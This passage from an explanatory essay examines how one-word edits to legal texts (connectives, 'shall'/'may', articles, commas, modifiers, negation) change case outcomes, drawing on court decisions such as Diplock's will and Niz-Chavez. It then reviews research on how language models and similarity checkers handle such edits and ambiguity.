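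Pulsifer would probably have lost under "or" on either justice's view. He also lost under "and", so swapping the words probably doesn't change the outcome under this statute today. Before March 2024, the swap was decisive in the courts that shared his reading. Anyone who builds test items by exchanging "and" and "or" and assuming that the answer flips would get this item wrong.

### The same word in a stock agreement

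Waystar, a Delaware company, dismissed its chief marketing officer, Tracey Weinberg, without cause in August 2021. That November she used her stock options to buy units in a related business for about $899,000. Within a week the company and its affiliates bought the units back for about $1.82 million, and she sued. Her agreements allowed a repurchase in the six months following "(x)" the end of her employment "and (y)" a breach of the restrictive covenants attached to each agreement, but she had not breached any of those covenants.

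The Delaware Supreme Court ruled for the company. In *Weinberg v. Waystar, Inc.*, Justice Valihura (2023) separated two questions that lawyers often confuse: whether "and" really means "or", and whether "and" joins two things *jointly*, so that only the combination counts, or *severally*, so that each counts by itself. "And" means "and" in both "assault and battery" and "drinking and driving", but a law against the first applies to someone who commits either act, while a law against the second applies only to someone who does both.

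In a grant of permission, "and" tends to have its several sense, meaning that each item can apply on its own. A guest told "you may have a yogurt, a muffin, and a bagel" can take just the muffin, while a guest told "you must take" them has to take all three. The clause in Weinberg gave the company an optional right, so the court found the several sense natural, and each event opened its own six-month window.

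The stronger argument was that requiring a breach for every repurchase would make some words surplus. Under two of Weinberg's three agreements, the usual repurchase price was fair market value, but after certain events, including a breach of covenant, the price was the lower of that value and what she had paid. If a breach were always required, the usual price could never apply.

Weinberg pointed out that her first agreement, which governed about 83% of the units, had only one price. The court replied that the same parties had signed identical repurchase clauses a day apart and that the clauses should mean the same thing. It added that on her reading the company could not buy back equity even from an employee fired for committing a felony, unless the employee had also broken a covenant.

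I doubt that every contract reader would have found the price argument, because it requires looking in a second contract to interpret "and" in the first. A tool that receives only the first agreement doesn't have the court's best evidence. Changing "and" to "or" wouldn't have helped Weinberg, but "following both (x) and (y)" would have given her a much better case.

### An "or" that defeated a bequest

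Caleb Diplock left most of his estate to "charitable or benevolent" objects in England and told his executors to choose them. *Return Sought*, a newspaper report in Papers Past, put the sum at £262,906. The executors had already paid it to more than 130 charities when relatives challenged the will. The Court of Appeal then declared the gift invalid.

English law required people to choose for themselves who would inherit and did not let them leave the choice to their executors. It made one exception, for charity, because centuries of decisions had settled fairly well what counts as charitable. No such body of law existed for "benevolent". The gift was therefore valid only if every object the executors could choose was a charitable one:

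- Charitable **and** benevolent: only objects that are both. All of them are charitable, so the gift is valid.
- Charitable **or** benevolent: objects that are either. Some may be benevolent without being charitable, so the whole gift fails.

In *Chichester Diocesan Fund & Board of Finance (Incorporated) v Simpson* (1944), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held by four to one that Caleb Diplock's gift to "charitable or benevolent" objects was void, even though his executors had paid the money to charities. Lord Macmillan said that under earlier decisions the gift would have been valid if Diplock had written "and" instead of "or". The case is unusually useful for a test because a judge supplied the other half of the minimal pair and stated its result.

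The majority considered whether "or" might introduce a second name for the same thing. Viscount Simon (1944), the Lord Chancellor, compared "the House of Lords or the Upper Chamber", which names one body twice, with "the House of Lords or the House of Commons", which names two. He read Diplock's phrase as naming two different things, like the second example.

Lord Wright, dissenting, thought Diplock had probably used two overlapping adjectives for a single class of good causes. He argued that a gift of "pigs or cows" offers a real choice, but "dishonest or unprincipled men" describes one kind of person. He also recalled a case in which a judge had read "and" as "or" and struck down a gift for "benevolent, charitable and religious purposes". Using "and" therefore did not guarantee that a gift would be valid, particularly in a longer list.

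Scottish courts had upheld gifts in very similar words, which Macmillan called "somewhat disconcerting". The effect of the "or" in Diplock's will therefore depended on which country's law applied, and a model asked about it in 1944 would have needed that information to answer.

### "Shall" and "may"

"Shall" usually imposes a duty, and "may" usually gives a choice. In *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016), the statute used both words in neighboring provisions. The Department of Veterans Affairs "shall award" a contract through a competition limited to veteran-owned small businesses if it reasonably expects at least two of them to bid and the price to be fair. For certain smaller contracts, it "may" skip the competition. The department bought an emergency notification service for four medical centers from a company that was not veteran-owned, without checking whether two veteran-owned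 firms would bid.

The department argued, and a lower court agreed, that "shall" was binding only until the department met its annual targets for hiring veterans' businesses, because the sentence begins by stating those targets as its purpose. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that limit. It held that a statement of purpose does not change a plain command, and that Congress's use of "may" in the neighboring provisions confirmed that "shall" was a command. The second point relies on the canon about changed terms, which met much more resistance in *Pulsifer*.

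Two years later, in a passage that Borel (2018) reproduces in *Interpretation (shall/may)*, the Court said that if Congress had wanted to give a judge more discretion, "it could have easily substituted 'may' for 'shall.'"

But courts do not always treat "shall" as decisive. In *Gutierrez de Martinez v. Lamagno* (1995), people sued an American drug enforcement agent over a car crash in Colombia. The Attorney General certified that the agent had been doing his job at the time. Under the statute, the United States "shall be substituted" as the defendant after such a certification. The government was immune from claims arising abroad, so the substitution would have ended the case.

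Five of the nine justices nevertheless held that a court could review the certification. They relied partly on a general presumption that courts can review official decisions, and remarked that legal writers sometimes use "shall" to mean "should", "will" or even "may". Replacing "shall" with "may" would probably not have changed the result.

Even when "shall" imposes a duty, it doesn't settle what happens to someone who breaks it. Kimble (2022), in *The Many Misuses of Shall*, quotes a 1982 Maryland decision about a procedural rule. The court said that "shall" made the rule mandatory, but that the trial judge did not have to dismiss the case because the rule prescribed no particular penalty. A model could therefore read "shall" correctly and still wrongly conclude that the case must be dismissed.

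### "A" notice

Some noncitizens facing deportation can ask to stay if they have lived in the United States for long enough. Time stops counting toward that requirement when the government serves "a notice to appear" containing details of the case, including the time and place of the hearing. The law firm Dorsey's *The Supreme Court Update* (2021) recounts that the government sent Agusto Niz-Chavez the required information in two documents, two months apart. The government argued that time stopped counting when the second one arrived.

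In *Niz-Chavez v. Garland* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the government. In the majority opinion, quoted by Law & Crime, Gorsuch reasoned that "a" notice suggests a single document to an ordinary reader. Without the article, "notice" can work like "information" or "warning", which a person can receive in installments.

Deleting "a" would therefore have removed one of the majority's main arguments. The result might still have been the same, because the official summary excerpted in Immigration Advocates Network's *Niz-Chavez v. Garland (Supreme Court NTA decision)* (2021) also lists the statute's structure and history as support for a single notice. Although the word "a" was strong evidence, three justices did not find it sufficient.

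### Kinds of decisive edit

The table lists kinds of edits that can decide a case, though none does so everywhere. The last column shows how secure the changed result is in each example.

| Kind of edit | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | Maine overtime law: "packing for shipment or distribution" → "packing for shipment, or distribution" | Distribution becomes a separate exempt activity, as the appeals court said |
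| Modifier | "Phones and tools kept in a locked van" → "Tools kept in a locked van and phones" | A phone stolen from a café goes from disputed to covered, on the natural reading |
| Connective | Diplock's will: "charitable or benevolent" → "charitable and benevolent" | The gift becomes valid, as Lord Macmillan said |
| Duty or permission | Veterans' contracts: "shall award" → "may award" | The department probably gains a choice |
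| Article | Deportation law: "a notice to appear" → "notice to appear" | The government gains an argument, but the result is uncertain |
| Changed term | Overnight exclusion: "motor vehicle" → "vehicle" | The plumber loses her claim for the trailer if "vehicle" has one meaning throughout |
| Added or deleted word | "Locked and secured" → "locked" | The insurer can no longer argue that the van needed an alarm |

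## What is the right answer when the canons conflict?

A test of a language model needs a *reference answer*, the answer it counts as correct. The court's decision is the obvious choice for a clause that reached a court, though judges often disagree about the same words. A test that treats the losing reading as a simple mistake would mark Justice Kagan's reading of the statute in *Lockhart* and Justice Gorsuch's reading of the one in *Pulsifer* as wrong.

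The canons don't resolve such disagreements. The two about modifiers contradict each other. *Statutory Interpretation From the Outside* (Tobia, Slocum and Nourse, 2022) cites a casebook that lists at least 161 canons, so both sides can often find one that helps.

Sometimes neither the wording nor a canon of grammar decides the case, as with the Maine overtime law and the Rogers pole agreement. A model given only the disputed sentence may still identify the winning side, because both disputes are famous and its training data probably includes accounts of them.

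A decision also covers only the words in front of the court. A minimal pair needs a correct answer for the edited version too, and judges rarely say what they would have done with different wording. The First Circuit did say this about the Maine comma, and Lord Macmillan did about the "or" in Diplock's will.

### Three standards of correctness

A reference answer can be based on what courts have held, what ordinary readers understand, or what a stated rule requires. These standards can give different answers for the same text. Suppose the question is whether the ten-year minimum applied to Lockhart. The Supreme Court held that it did, so "yes" is correct as a statement of law. If the model must apply the series-qualifier canon, the correct answer is "no". If the question is how most people would read the statute's list of crimes, grading the answer requires a survey.

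| Standard | Source of the reference answer | Edits it can grade | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What courts held | A decision on the same text | Those where a court said what both wordings mean, such as the comma after "shipment" | Few edits qualify, and the answer can depend on the place and date |
| What ordinary readers understand | A survey | Those that change most readers' answers, such as "may" → "shall" | Readers may not know the relevant law or the rest of the document |
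| What a stated rule requires | A rule in the document or the question | Any edit the rule clearly covers, including commas and modifiers | A court might not apply that rule |

The first two standards lead to different answers in Pulsifer's case, because ordinary usage favored him but the Court ruled against him. A question such as "What does this clause mean?" doesn't specify which answer the model should give.

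Legal documents sometimes state how they should be interpreted. For example, Congress has enacted the canon that singular words include the plural. Suppose the plumber's second policy, which covers "phones, laptops and tools kept in a locked van", adds this sentence: "A condition at the end of a list applies to every item." The insurer then owes her nothing for the phone stolen from a café. If the added sentence instead ends with "applies only to the last item", the insurer has to pay. That edit is decisive and its result is certain. But the test now measures whether a model follows an explicit instruction, which is weak evidence of whether it knows how courts read lists.

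### Do ordinary readers follow the canons?

Courts often justify canons as descriptions of how ordinary people understand language. Tobia and colleagues tested that claim for fourteen canons on 4,500 people in the United States, recruited with quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each participant read short rules in one of three forms: a law, a company's rule for its employees, or a rule containing made-up words, such as a ban on anyone who would "jiman patols". For each rule, they chose the meaning they thought best.

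The researchers provided little context to test whether the wording alone would lead people to a canon's result. Their main analysis used only each person's first answer, so that earlier questions could not influence it.

Participants read "may" as permission and "shall" as a duty, as the canons predict. Their readings of "or" were less predictable. Lawyers usually take a law about "property or buildings" to cover either one or both, but many participants chose "both property and buildings", and many others chose "either property or buildings, but not both".

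The question about modifiers used a parking rule: "In parking area A, people may park cars, mopeds, and trucks on weekends." Under the last-antecedent rule, cars can park there on any day. Most people who were shown the rule as a law or a company policy thought that "on weekends" applied to all three vehicles, as the series-qualifier canon predicts. Adding a comma before "on weekends" made no significant difference. Neither did replacing "trucks" with "food trucks", which the researchers had thought might set the last item apart.

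This is weaker evidence against the last-antecedent rule than it may seem. "On weekends" says when people may park, so it naturally modifies the verb "park" and covers every vehicle. "Involving a minor or ward" describes a crime, and it could easily describe only the nearest one. When the parking rule had made-up words, readers couldn't tell that the final phrase was a time, and neither reading was significantly more common. The essay also mentions earlier research in which people often connected a phrase to the nearest words it could modify. In "John said Bill died yesterday", for example, they take "yesterday" to mean when Bill died, not when John said it.

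Another question, modeled closely on the Maine overtime law, asked whether "packing for shipment or distribution" makes distribution an activity of its own. People who saw the phrase presented as a law were divided, and adding a comma after "shipment" did not significantly change their answers. The researchers put the same questions to 122 law students who were starting a course on legislation. Most treated distribution as a kind of packing when the comma was absent and as a separate activity when it was present.

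Courts say that adding this comma is decisive, and most of the law students agreed. The comma may make no difference to ordinary readers, but the survey can't establish that. About 1,480 people answered the legal versions and there were 22 questions, so each wording got roughly 67 first answers. With samples that small, the survey would probably have missed the effect of a comma that changed one reader's mind in ten.

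Ordinary readers may not want their own reading to prevail. Tobia, Slocum and Nourse (2023) report in *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People* that people defer to legal experts about technical meanings. Lay readers may also follow value-based rules, such as Maine's preference for workers. Tobia and Slocum (2022) argue in *The Interpretation of Law* that some of these rules are also canons of language, and they tested whether 1,520 people follow such rules.

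### Alito's proposal to count sentences

Justice Alito suggested a different kind of evidence in his separate opinion in the Facebook case. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito Pokes Justice Sotomayor Over Canons of Construction*, he called the strength of a canon "an empirical question" that researchers might answer with a *corpus*, a large database of real English. They could collect sentences with a list and a modifier and count how often the modifier applies to the whole list. Alito suspected that it would in some sentences but not in others, and that the subject matter would make the meaning of most sentences clear regardless of their structure.

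Justice Sotomayor replied in a footnote that Justice Alito's counterexamples had a different structure from the law on automatic dialing. She thought courts should use canons methodically, to check their assumptions about how people understand words. Crews (2021) sided with Alito in *The So-Called Series-Qualifier Canon*, arguing that the modern canon distorts a narrower English principle and does not necessarily describe ordinary usage. Heilpern (2021) reported that researchers were testing both modifier canons on a corpus of federal statutes but had not yet published their results.

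A corpus shows how writers use a structure, and a survey shows how readers understand a particular sentence, but neither can decide a disputed clause by itself. If modifiers applied to the whole list in 70% of sentences with a given structure, the series-qualifier canon would usually be right, but an answer key that always followed it would be wrong about the other 30%. Alito warned that treating canons as rigid rules would reduce interpretation to "a series of if-then computations". His warning also applies to a test whose answers all come from one canon.

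### Can models recognize a canon?

Some tests measure whether a model can identify the kind of argument a judge is making. LegalBench, a large 2023 collection of legal tasks, included two early examples. In both, the model read a paragraph from a court opinion. One task was to say whether the judge relied on dictionaries, and the other was whether the judge relied on a term's ordinary meaning.

*Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level* (Ringe, 2026) tests models on a harder version of this task, using 28 decisions of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. German lawyers traditionally distinguish arguments from a law's wording, structure, history and purpose. The models saw one sentence that stated an interpretation and another that might support it, and had to say whether the second used a given type of argument.

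The type of argument can be hard to identify. In one decision, the court interpreted section 37 of the electoral law by noting that section 46 refers to a "redetermination" of the result. Ringe classifies this as an argument from structure because the court used one section to interpret another, although the quoted word makes it look like an argument about wording.

Four models took the test: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and MiniMax M3. Ringe scored them with F1, a measure that falls when a model misses a sentence it should have flagged or flags one it shouldn't have. Their averages ranged from 70.4 to 79.2 out of 100, but those figures cover seven tasks, of which only four concern the canons. Averaged over all the models and prompts, the scores for the canons were:

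- 82.9 for wording
- 70.9 for purpose
- 70.2 for history
- 58.4 for structure

The models often relied on superficial cues: they tended to report an argument about wording when the German word for "wording" appeared, and an argument from structure when the court cited another provision. The figures are rough because each canon had only about 30 positive examples in the final test, and a single doctoral student in law labeled all of them. None of the four models was among the leading ones of 2026, and Ringe says it is unclear how much better the most capable models would do.

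Even a perfect score would not show that a model reads clauses correctly. Most people in the American survey had never been taught the canons, yet their answers matched many of the canons. Kagan and Sotomayor both knew the canons well and still disagreed about the statute in Lockhart. A model could label Sotomayor's argument "last-antecedent rule" and then apply the rule to the wrong noun when asked about the plumber's phone.

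### What happens when a model is told which canon to use?

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, gave models instructions about how to interpret rules. The rules were 56 principles for chatbots rather than statutes, and were adapted from a document Anthropic published in 2023. Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families read real chatbot conversations and judged whether each reply complied with a rule. With no guidance on interpretation, the models often disagreed. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented on more than half of the replies.

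The researchers then repeated the judgments for the five most disputed rules and 5,000 conversations under each of twelve instructions. These included reading the rule narrowly, reading it broadly according to its purpose, and applying a canon adapted from *Reading Law*. They measured disagreement as *entropy*, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of models giving each answer. Entropy is 0 when all five models agree, about 0.72 when one dissents and about 0.97 when they split three to two.

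Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no instruction. How much an instruction helped depended on the rule. Many instructions reduced disagreement about a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for a rule about wanting humanity to benefit.

More agreement among models doesn't mean their answers are more often correct, and the study had no reference answers to check them against. Five models might all agree that Lockhart's minimum sentence applied if they were told to use the last-antecedent rule, and all agree that it didn't if they were told to use the series-qualifier canon.

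A second experiment reduced disagreement by rewriting the rules. This time a single model judged the replies under all twelve instructions. One original rule said that a reply must "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty. After this was changed to "must not promote or condone", average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. But the edit was decisive in the sense used for contracts, because it changed what the rule requires. A neutral history of torture that takes no position satisfies the new rule and arguably breaks the old one. Most of the seven people who reviewed the rewrites saw no substantial change in meaning, although the paper notes the difference.

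### When is "this is ambiguous" correct?

He and colleagues treated disagreement among models as a problem to reduce. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, object that disagreement can be a sign that several readings are reasonable. They call it *ambiguity collapse* when a model settles on one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the process by which people would normally argue about it. If all five models had agreed, the choice between readings would still have been real but harder to see.

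Gur-Arieh and colleagues take their legal example from an insurance dispute about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom consulted ChatGPT about the word's ordinary meaning. The researchers report that the model answered yes to some prompts and no to others, each time with a tidy explanation. They question whether there was only one correct answer, while critics usually ask whether a model can find it. A judge who chooses a meaning has to give reasons that the losing side can challenge on appeal, but a chatbot's confident answer can make the choice look like a fact about English.

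The paper asks models to hedge only in some cases. It excludes words with one clearly correct sense in context, and it acknowledges that a model often has to pick a reading to be useful.

A legal test should count "this is ambiguous" as correct when the material supports two readings and no stated rule or binding decision settles which one applies. The plumber's phone meets that standard, but her locked van under the "or" policy does not, so a model that calls that clause ambiguous has misread it. A test needs both kinds of clause, because otherwise a model could score well by calling everything ambiguous.

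A model shouldn't earn full credit just for calling the plumber's policy ambiguous. A full answer gives both readings and explains whether her phone is covered under each. The ambiguity may also help her, because many courts interpret unclear insurance clauses in the policyholder's favor. This could be her best argument, and a model that only answers "not covered" leaves it out.

An edit can also make a clear clause ambiguous. The Maine statute, for example, is clear with the comma and ambiguous without it, so a test that accepts only "exempt" and "not exempt" can't grade the pair properly. The models in He and colleagues' study couldn't answer "ambiguous" either, since they had to answer yes or no and add a confidence score.

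Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe one way to find ambiguous cases without relying on the model to flag them. A content-moderation system checks the same post against several paraphrases of a policy and sends it to a person if the results differ. A law firm could do the same with paraphrases of a question about a contract. But a model may also give inconsistent answers about a clear clause, so a lawyer would still have to check whether the contract or the model caused the inconsistency.

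## Do models register a one-word change in a legal sentence?

A model given both versions of a clause only needs to notice the changed word and judge whether the change matters. Gaurab Baral's *LexFlip* (September 2026) tests how well software does this, using 373 French minimal pairs from Quebec's Automobile Insurance Act and Highway Safety Code.

The test is for software that checks whether a plain-language rewrite of a legal text still means the same thing. Developers usually require such software to give its top score to a sentence paired with itself and its bottom score to two unrelated sentences. A program that only counts shared words can meet both requirements, so meeting them doesn't show whether the software responds to legal meaning.

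All the edits in *LexFlip* are meant to be decisive. Most replace "must" with "may" or the reverse. Others delete "not", multiply an amount by ten, or swap "insurer" and "insured". The overlap between the original and edited sentences is the number of tokens they share divided by the number that appear in either, and it averages 0.93. For example, replacing one word in a sentence of 28 different words leaves 27 shared out of 29, which is 0.93. A grammar filter removed edits that read badly, because a checker could otherwise spot the edited sentence by its awkward wording.

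### Measuring the size of the reaction

Different checkers use different scales, so Baral measured how much of its own working range each one spends on a decisive edit:

margin = (identical score − edited score) / (identical score − unrelated score)

A margin of 0 means the checker treats the edited sentence as identical to the original, and a margin of 1 means it treats the two as unrelated. The ideal margin is probably below 1, since changing "must" to "may" in a traffic rule doesn't change the rule's subject.

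The 13 checkers include three main types. *Embedding* measures turn text into lists of numbers and compare the lists, and BERTScore does this token by token. *Entailment* measures come from programs trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The two-way version tests both directions and keeps the lower score. The third type is a *model judge*, here the chatbot model deepseek-chat, which rated from 1 to 10 how well the second sentence preserved the legal meaning of the first. These are the average scores, with the judge's ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

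| Checker | Identical | Edited | Unrelated | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 0.670 |
| Model judge | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 0.370 |
| Share of tokens in common | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.089 | 0.079 |
| LaBSE, an embedding measure | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.292 | 0.039 |
| BERTScore with CamemBERTv2 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.193 | 0.022 |

For the judge, the formula gives (1.000 − 0.632) / (1.000 − 0.006) = 0.368 / 0.994 = 0.370. For two-way entailment, it gives (0.784 − 0.265) / (0.784 − 0.010) = 0.519 / 0.774, or about 0.67.

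The seven embedding and BERTScore measures had margins between 0.022 and 0.039, which is worse than counting shared tokens. They ranked the identical pair above the edited one every time, but the gap was too small to be useful. A firm that sent every rewrite scoring below 0.95 to a lawyer would, on average, miss these edits.

Entailment does better partly because many legal edits break the inference in only one direction. If a driver must stop, it follows that she may stop, but not the other way round. Checking either direction alone gave a margin below 0.5, while checking both gave 0.670. The usual trials would still have rejected this checker. Its average score for a sentence paired with itself was only 0.78, and just 1.3% of sentences reached the 99% needed to pass the first trial.

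Some of that advantage may come from familiarity, because training data for entailment programs is full of contrasts such as "all" against "some" and sentences with and without "not". The program may therefore have reacted to the form of the edits rather than to their legal consequences.

### "And", "or" and the wrong party

The results varied a great deal with the kind of edit. The figures below are averages over all 13 checkers, with the edits translated into English:

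| Edit | Pairs | Average margin |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "not" | 21 | 0.333 |
| "before" ↔ "after" | 9 | 0.272 |
| Multiply an amount by ten | 21 | 0.256 |
| "must" → "may" | 82 | 0.241 |
| "may" → "must" | 111 | 0.167 |
| "all the" → "certain" | 42 | 0.153 |
| "and" ↔ "or" | 53 | 0.069 |
| "insurer" ↔ "insured" | 14 | 0.035 |
| All edits, including some not listed | 373 | 0.155 |

Most of the 13 checkers barely respond to any edit, which lowers the figures in every row, but this can't fully explain the low figure for "and" and "or". Nine of the checkers compare words, embeddings or lengths and give their highest score to identical sentences, so their margins can't be negative. Even if all nine had margins of zero on these edits, the three entailment measures and the judge could have averaged at most 0.22, compared with 0.48 over the whole set. For "insurer" and "insured", the same calculation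 gives a maximum of 0.11.

Missing the swap of parties is the more alarming failure, although 14 pairs is a small sample. If the plumber's policy says that "the insured" instead of "the insurer" must pay for the stolen tools, she has no coverage for them. The weak reaction to swapping "and" and "or" is harder to interpret, because the swap doesn't always change a provision's legal effect, as the Supreme Court's safety-valve case showed. *LexFlip* puts these swaps in a second tier, separate from the edits it treats as unambiguous.

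There is separate evidence that models confuse "and" with "or" when they apply conditions. *OrLog* (2026) describes a system for search queries with several conditions, in which a model judges each condition and a logic program combines the judgments. The system hardly improved on a model working alone for "A and B" queries. It improved the most for "A or B" queries, with both Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The models working alone tended to reject an item that met one condition because it didn't meet both. The plumber would lose her claim under the "or" policy by the same reasoning. The paper bases this finding on a reading of the models' answers and doesn't report how often the error occurred. Neither model is recent.

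### What the judge was asked to do

The judge model scored the edited sentence no lower than an identical copy in about one in seven pairs. These are the pairs where the model is most likely to have missed the change, though it may have registered the changed word and treated it as unimportant.

The judge also scored opposite edits very differently. It gave an average of 4.72 out of 10 when "may" replaced "must", and 8.02 when "must" replaced "may". Baral concludes that the judge was rating how serious a change looked rather than whether the legal meaning had stayed the same.

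A change in either direction can matter to the plumber. If "the insurer must pay within 30 days" becomes "may pay", she clearly loses a right. If "the insurer may inspect the van before refusing a claim" becomes "must inspect", she gains an argument whenever the insurer refuses without looking. The judge probably didn't overlook the added "must". *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) found that most models were much more likely to say a sentence states an obligation when it contained a word such as "must", even in everyday sentences about common sense.

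The scoring instructions had a large effect. They came from an earlier project in which law students rated simplified insurance clauses, and they required the judge model to deduct one point for each legal error, using a list of four error types. Reversing a clause is a single error, so following the rule literally would have produced a score of 9 out of 10, but the model's average was 6.69. With the prompt closest to the students' rules, the margin was 0.421. A bare instruction without the list of error types raised it to 0.687, slightly above two-way entailment. Repeating the test with the same prompt changed the figure by 0.002, so the improvement wasn't noise. The difference between changing "must" to "may" and changing "may" to "must" remained with every version of the prompt.

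Agreement with human raters was a poor guide to which checker to trust. On the insurance clauses, the difference in length between the original and the rewrite had a correlation of 0.641 with the students' ratings. The model judge did better, at 0.755, but the best embedding or entailment measure reached only 0.482. The students deducted points for errors, most often omissions, and omissions make a rewrite shorter. But on the edited statutes, length had the lowest margin of any checker, 0.011. A vendor who picked the checker that agreed best with the raters could easily pick one that hardly reacts to a one-word change involving "may".

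*LexFlip* tests only one model as a judge, deepseek-chat, which was not among the leading models of late 2026. It treats every edit as a change in the law by definition, but no lawyer confirmed this. In *Gutierrez de Martinez*, for example, replacing "shall" with "may" would probably have changed nothing. The set includes no harmless paraphrases for comparison, so a checker that marked down every edit would score well. It also has no edits that change commas or move modifiers, and the nearest evidence on those comes from experiments on ordinary sentences.

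### Modifiers: the nearest noun

In an early experiment, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023, *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*) gave ChatGPT and Vicuna, an open model, sentences such as "The hunter killed the dangerous poacher with a rifle." The phrase "with a rifle" can describe the killing or the poacher. People are more likely to connect it to the poacher if the story has introduced two poachers, because that detail then identifies which one died.

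Neither model used this clue. ChatGPT connected the rifle to the poacher 6% of the time whether there was one poacher or two. The word "dangerous" may already have shown which of the two poachers was meant, making the clue unnecessary, so the researchers removed the word when they tested Vicuna. Vicuna made the connection 36% of the time with one poacher and 37% with two.

Vicuna's answers depended far more on the question. It answered yes 97% of the time when asked whether the hunter used a rifle and 72% of the time when asked whether the poacher had one, so it must often have attached the same phrase to both. A lawyer using such a model could get a yes to both "Does the locked-van condition apply to tools only?" and "Does it apply to phones?" ChatGPT was much more consistent, answering yes to the hunter question 97% of the time and to the poacher question 9% of the time.

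Lee, Scheinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Who Relies More on World Knowledge and Bias for Syntactic Ambiguity Resolution*, tested stronger models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. In "The doctor met the son of the man who had a beard", either the son or the man could have the beard. English speakers chose the son, the more distant noun, 27% of the time, and the models about 10%. The models also preferred the nearer noun in Spanish, Russian, Japanese and Korean, where people tend to prefer the more distant one.

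This looks like the last-antecedent rule, including its exception for contrary evidence. When the sentence mentioned "the son of the woman who had a beard", the models almost always attributed the beard to the son. People did so only 64% of the time and otherwise apparently accepted that the woman had a beard. The models therefore applied the default more consistently than people did, and also abandoned it more consistently when the result seemed implausible.

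Weaker clues to a sentence's meaning may not be enough to guide a language model. *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (Karakaş, 2026) used Turkish sentences with two possible readings, one more likely than the other. One sentence mentioned the bodyguard of a fashion model "who ran away from reporters". The fashion model is more likely to have run, but the bodyguard could have. Plausibility strongly influenced the 86 people whose answers were counted, but its effects on three language models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, were weak, unstable or reversed.

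The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Turkish study used smaller models and compared the probabilities they gave to two continuations, while Lee and colleagues asked a direct question with two possible answers. A bearded woman is also a much stronger clue than a running bodyguard. But the clues in *Lockhart* were the weaker kind, since neither reading was absurd.

The sentences in all three experiments contain a phrase that could attach to either of two nouns, such as a son or his father. None has a modifier after a parallel list, as in "phones, laptops and tools kept in a locked van", so the experiments also don't test the conflict between the last-antecedent rule and the series-qualifier canon.

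### Scope: one lock or several?

Suppose the plumber's policy says that "an approved lock must secure every door" of her van. One central lock might be enough, or each door might need its own. This is an ambiguity of *scope*: whether "every" applies within "an" or the reverse. Reordering the words can change which reading comes to mind first.

Fang, Li and Cong (2025), in *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs*, tested how models interpret pairs such as "Every child climbed a tree" and "A child climbed every tree". They put each sentence after a short story that fitted one of its readings and measured the probability the model assigned to the sentence. For "Every child climbed a tree", most models preferred the reading in which the children climb different trees, as people do. For "A child climbed every tree", people favor the reading in which one child climbs all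 the trees, but most models leaned toward a different child for each tree.

Those models were tiny by current standards, with at most 7 billion parameters, and several dated from 2018 or 2019, so the result provides very little evidence about a model that a law firm would use today. *Zero and Few-shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs* (2023) found that models translating ambiguous sentences into logical formulas tended to produce one reading and never the other. This problem would matter more if it persists. For scope ambiguities, the models' reading usually matched the one people prefer, but the plumber's insurer could argue for the other one.

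### Negation: registering without answering

Deleting "not" produced the largest reaction in *LexFlip*, which gave checkers both sentences. Models do much worse when they receive only the sentence with "not" and have to act on it.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave six open models unfinished sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", each paired with the same sentence without "not". They then looked at the numerical score that the model assigned to each possible next word. Call the right answer with "not" *dog* and the right answer without it *frog*, and let *lead* be the score for *dog* minus the score for *frog*. Two different conditions then matter:

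- The model has reacted to "not" in the right direction if its lead is higher with "not" than without it.
- The model answers correctly if its lead with "not" is above zero.

Suppose *frog* is ahead by 8 points without "not" and by 2 points with it. Adding the word has cut the lead sharply, but the model still prefers *frog*. This happened often. Adding "not" shifted the models' preferences in the right direction in 95% to 98% of the pairs, but they preferred the right answer to the "not" version in only 45% to 58%, compared with 92% to 97% for the version without it. One of the failures was "An animal that cannot fly is a bird."

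Zhou and colleagues traced much of the problem to the later stages of processing, where some components make words that often occur together, such as "fly" and "bird", more likely. Switching off the late components raised accuracy from 50.5% to 67.8% for Llama-3.1 and from 45.2% to 65.9% for Mistral. These figures somewhat overstate the gains because they use the cutoff point that worked best for each model. But they are good evidence that the models had already used the "not" and that later processing partly undid its effect.

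Newer commercial models fail too, at least on strange questions. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) added a negation to questions that a model had answered correctly. One example is "What is not the capital of Spain?", where any city except Madrid is correct. The eight models repeated their original answers in 37% to 71% of cases. GPT-5.6 Luna did so 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40%.

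People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model may reasonably treat the "not" as a typing error and answer the question without it. That reasoning doesn't apply to an exclusion in an insurance policy, where "does not cover" is a normal phrase. The percentages probably don't carry over to contracts. But models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it initially, and that pattern might carry over. If so, a model that is very confident that theft policies cover tools in locked vans would be more likely to miss a "not" in that sentence.

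The two papers give different accounts of how models process negation when they succeed. Zhou and colleagues found that models mainly build a representation of the negated idea, so that "not gas" becomes something like "solid" or "liquid". Yoon and colleagues found that models suppress the original answer and promote a usual substitute of the same type, such as Paris in place of Madrid. On either account, the model fails when its support for the familiar answer is too strong.

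### Commas

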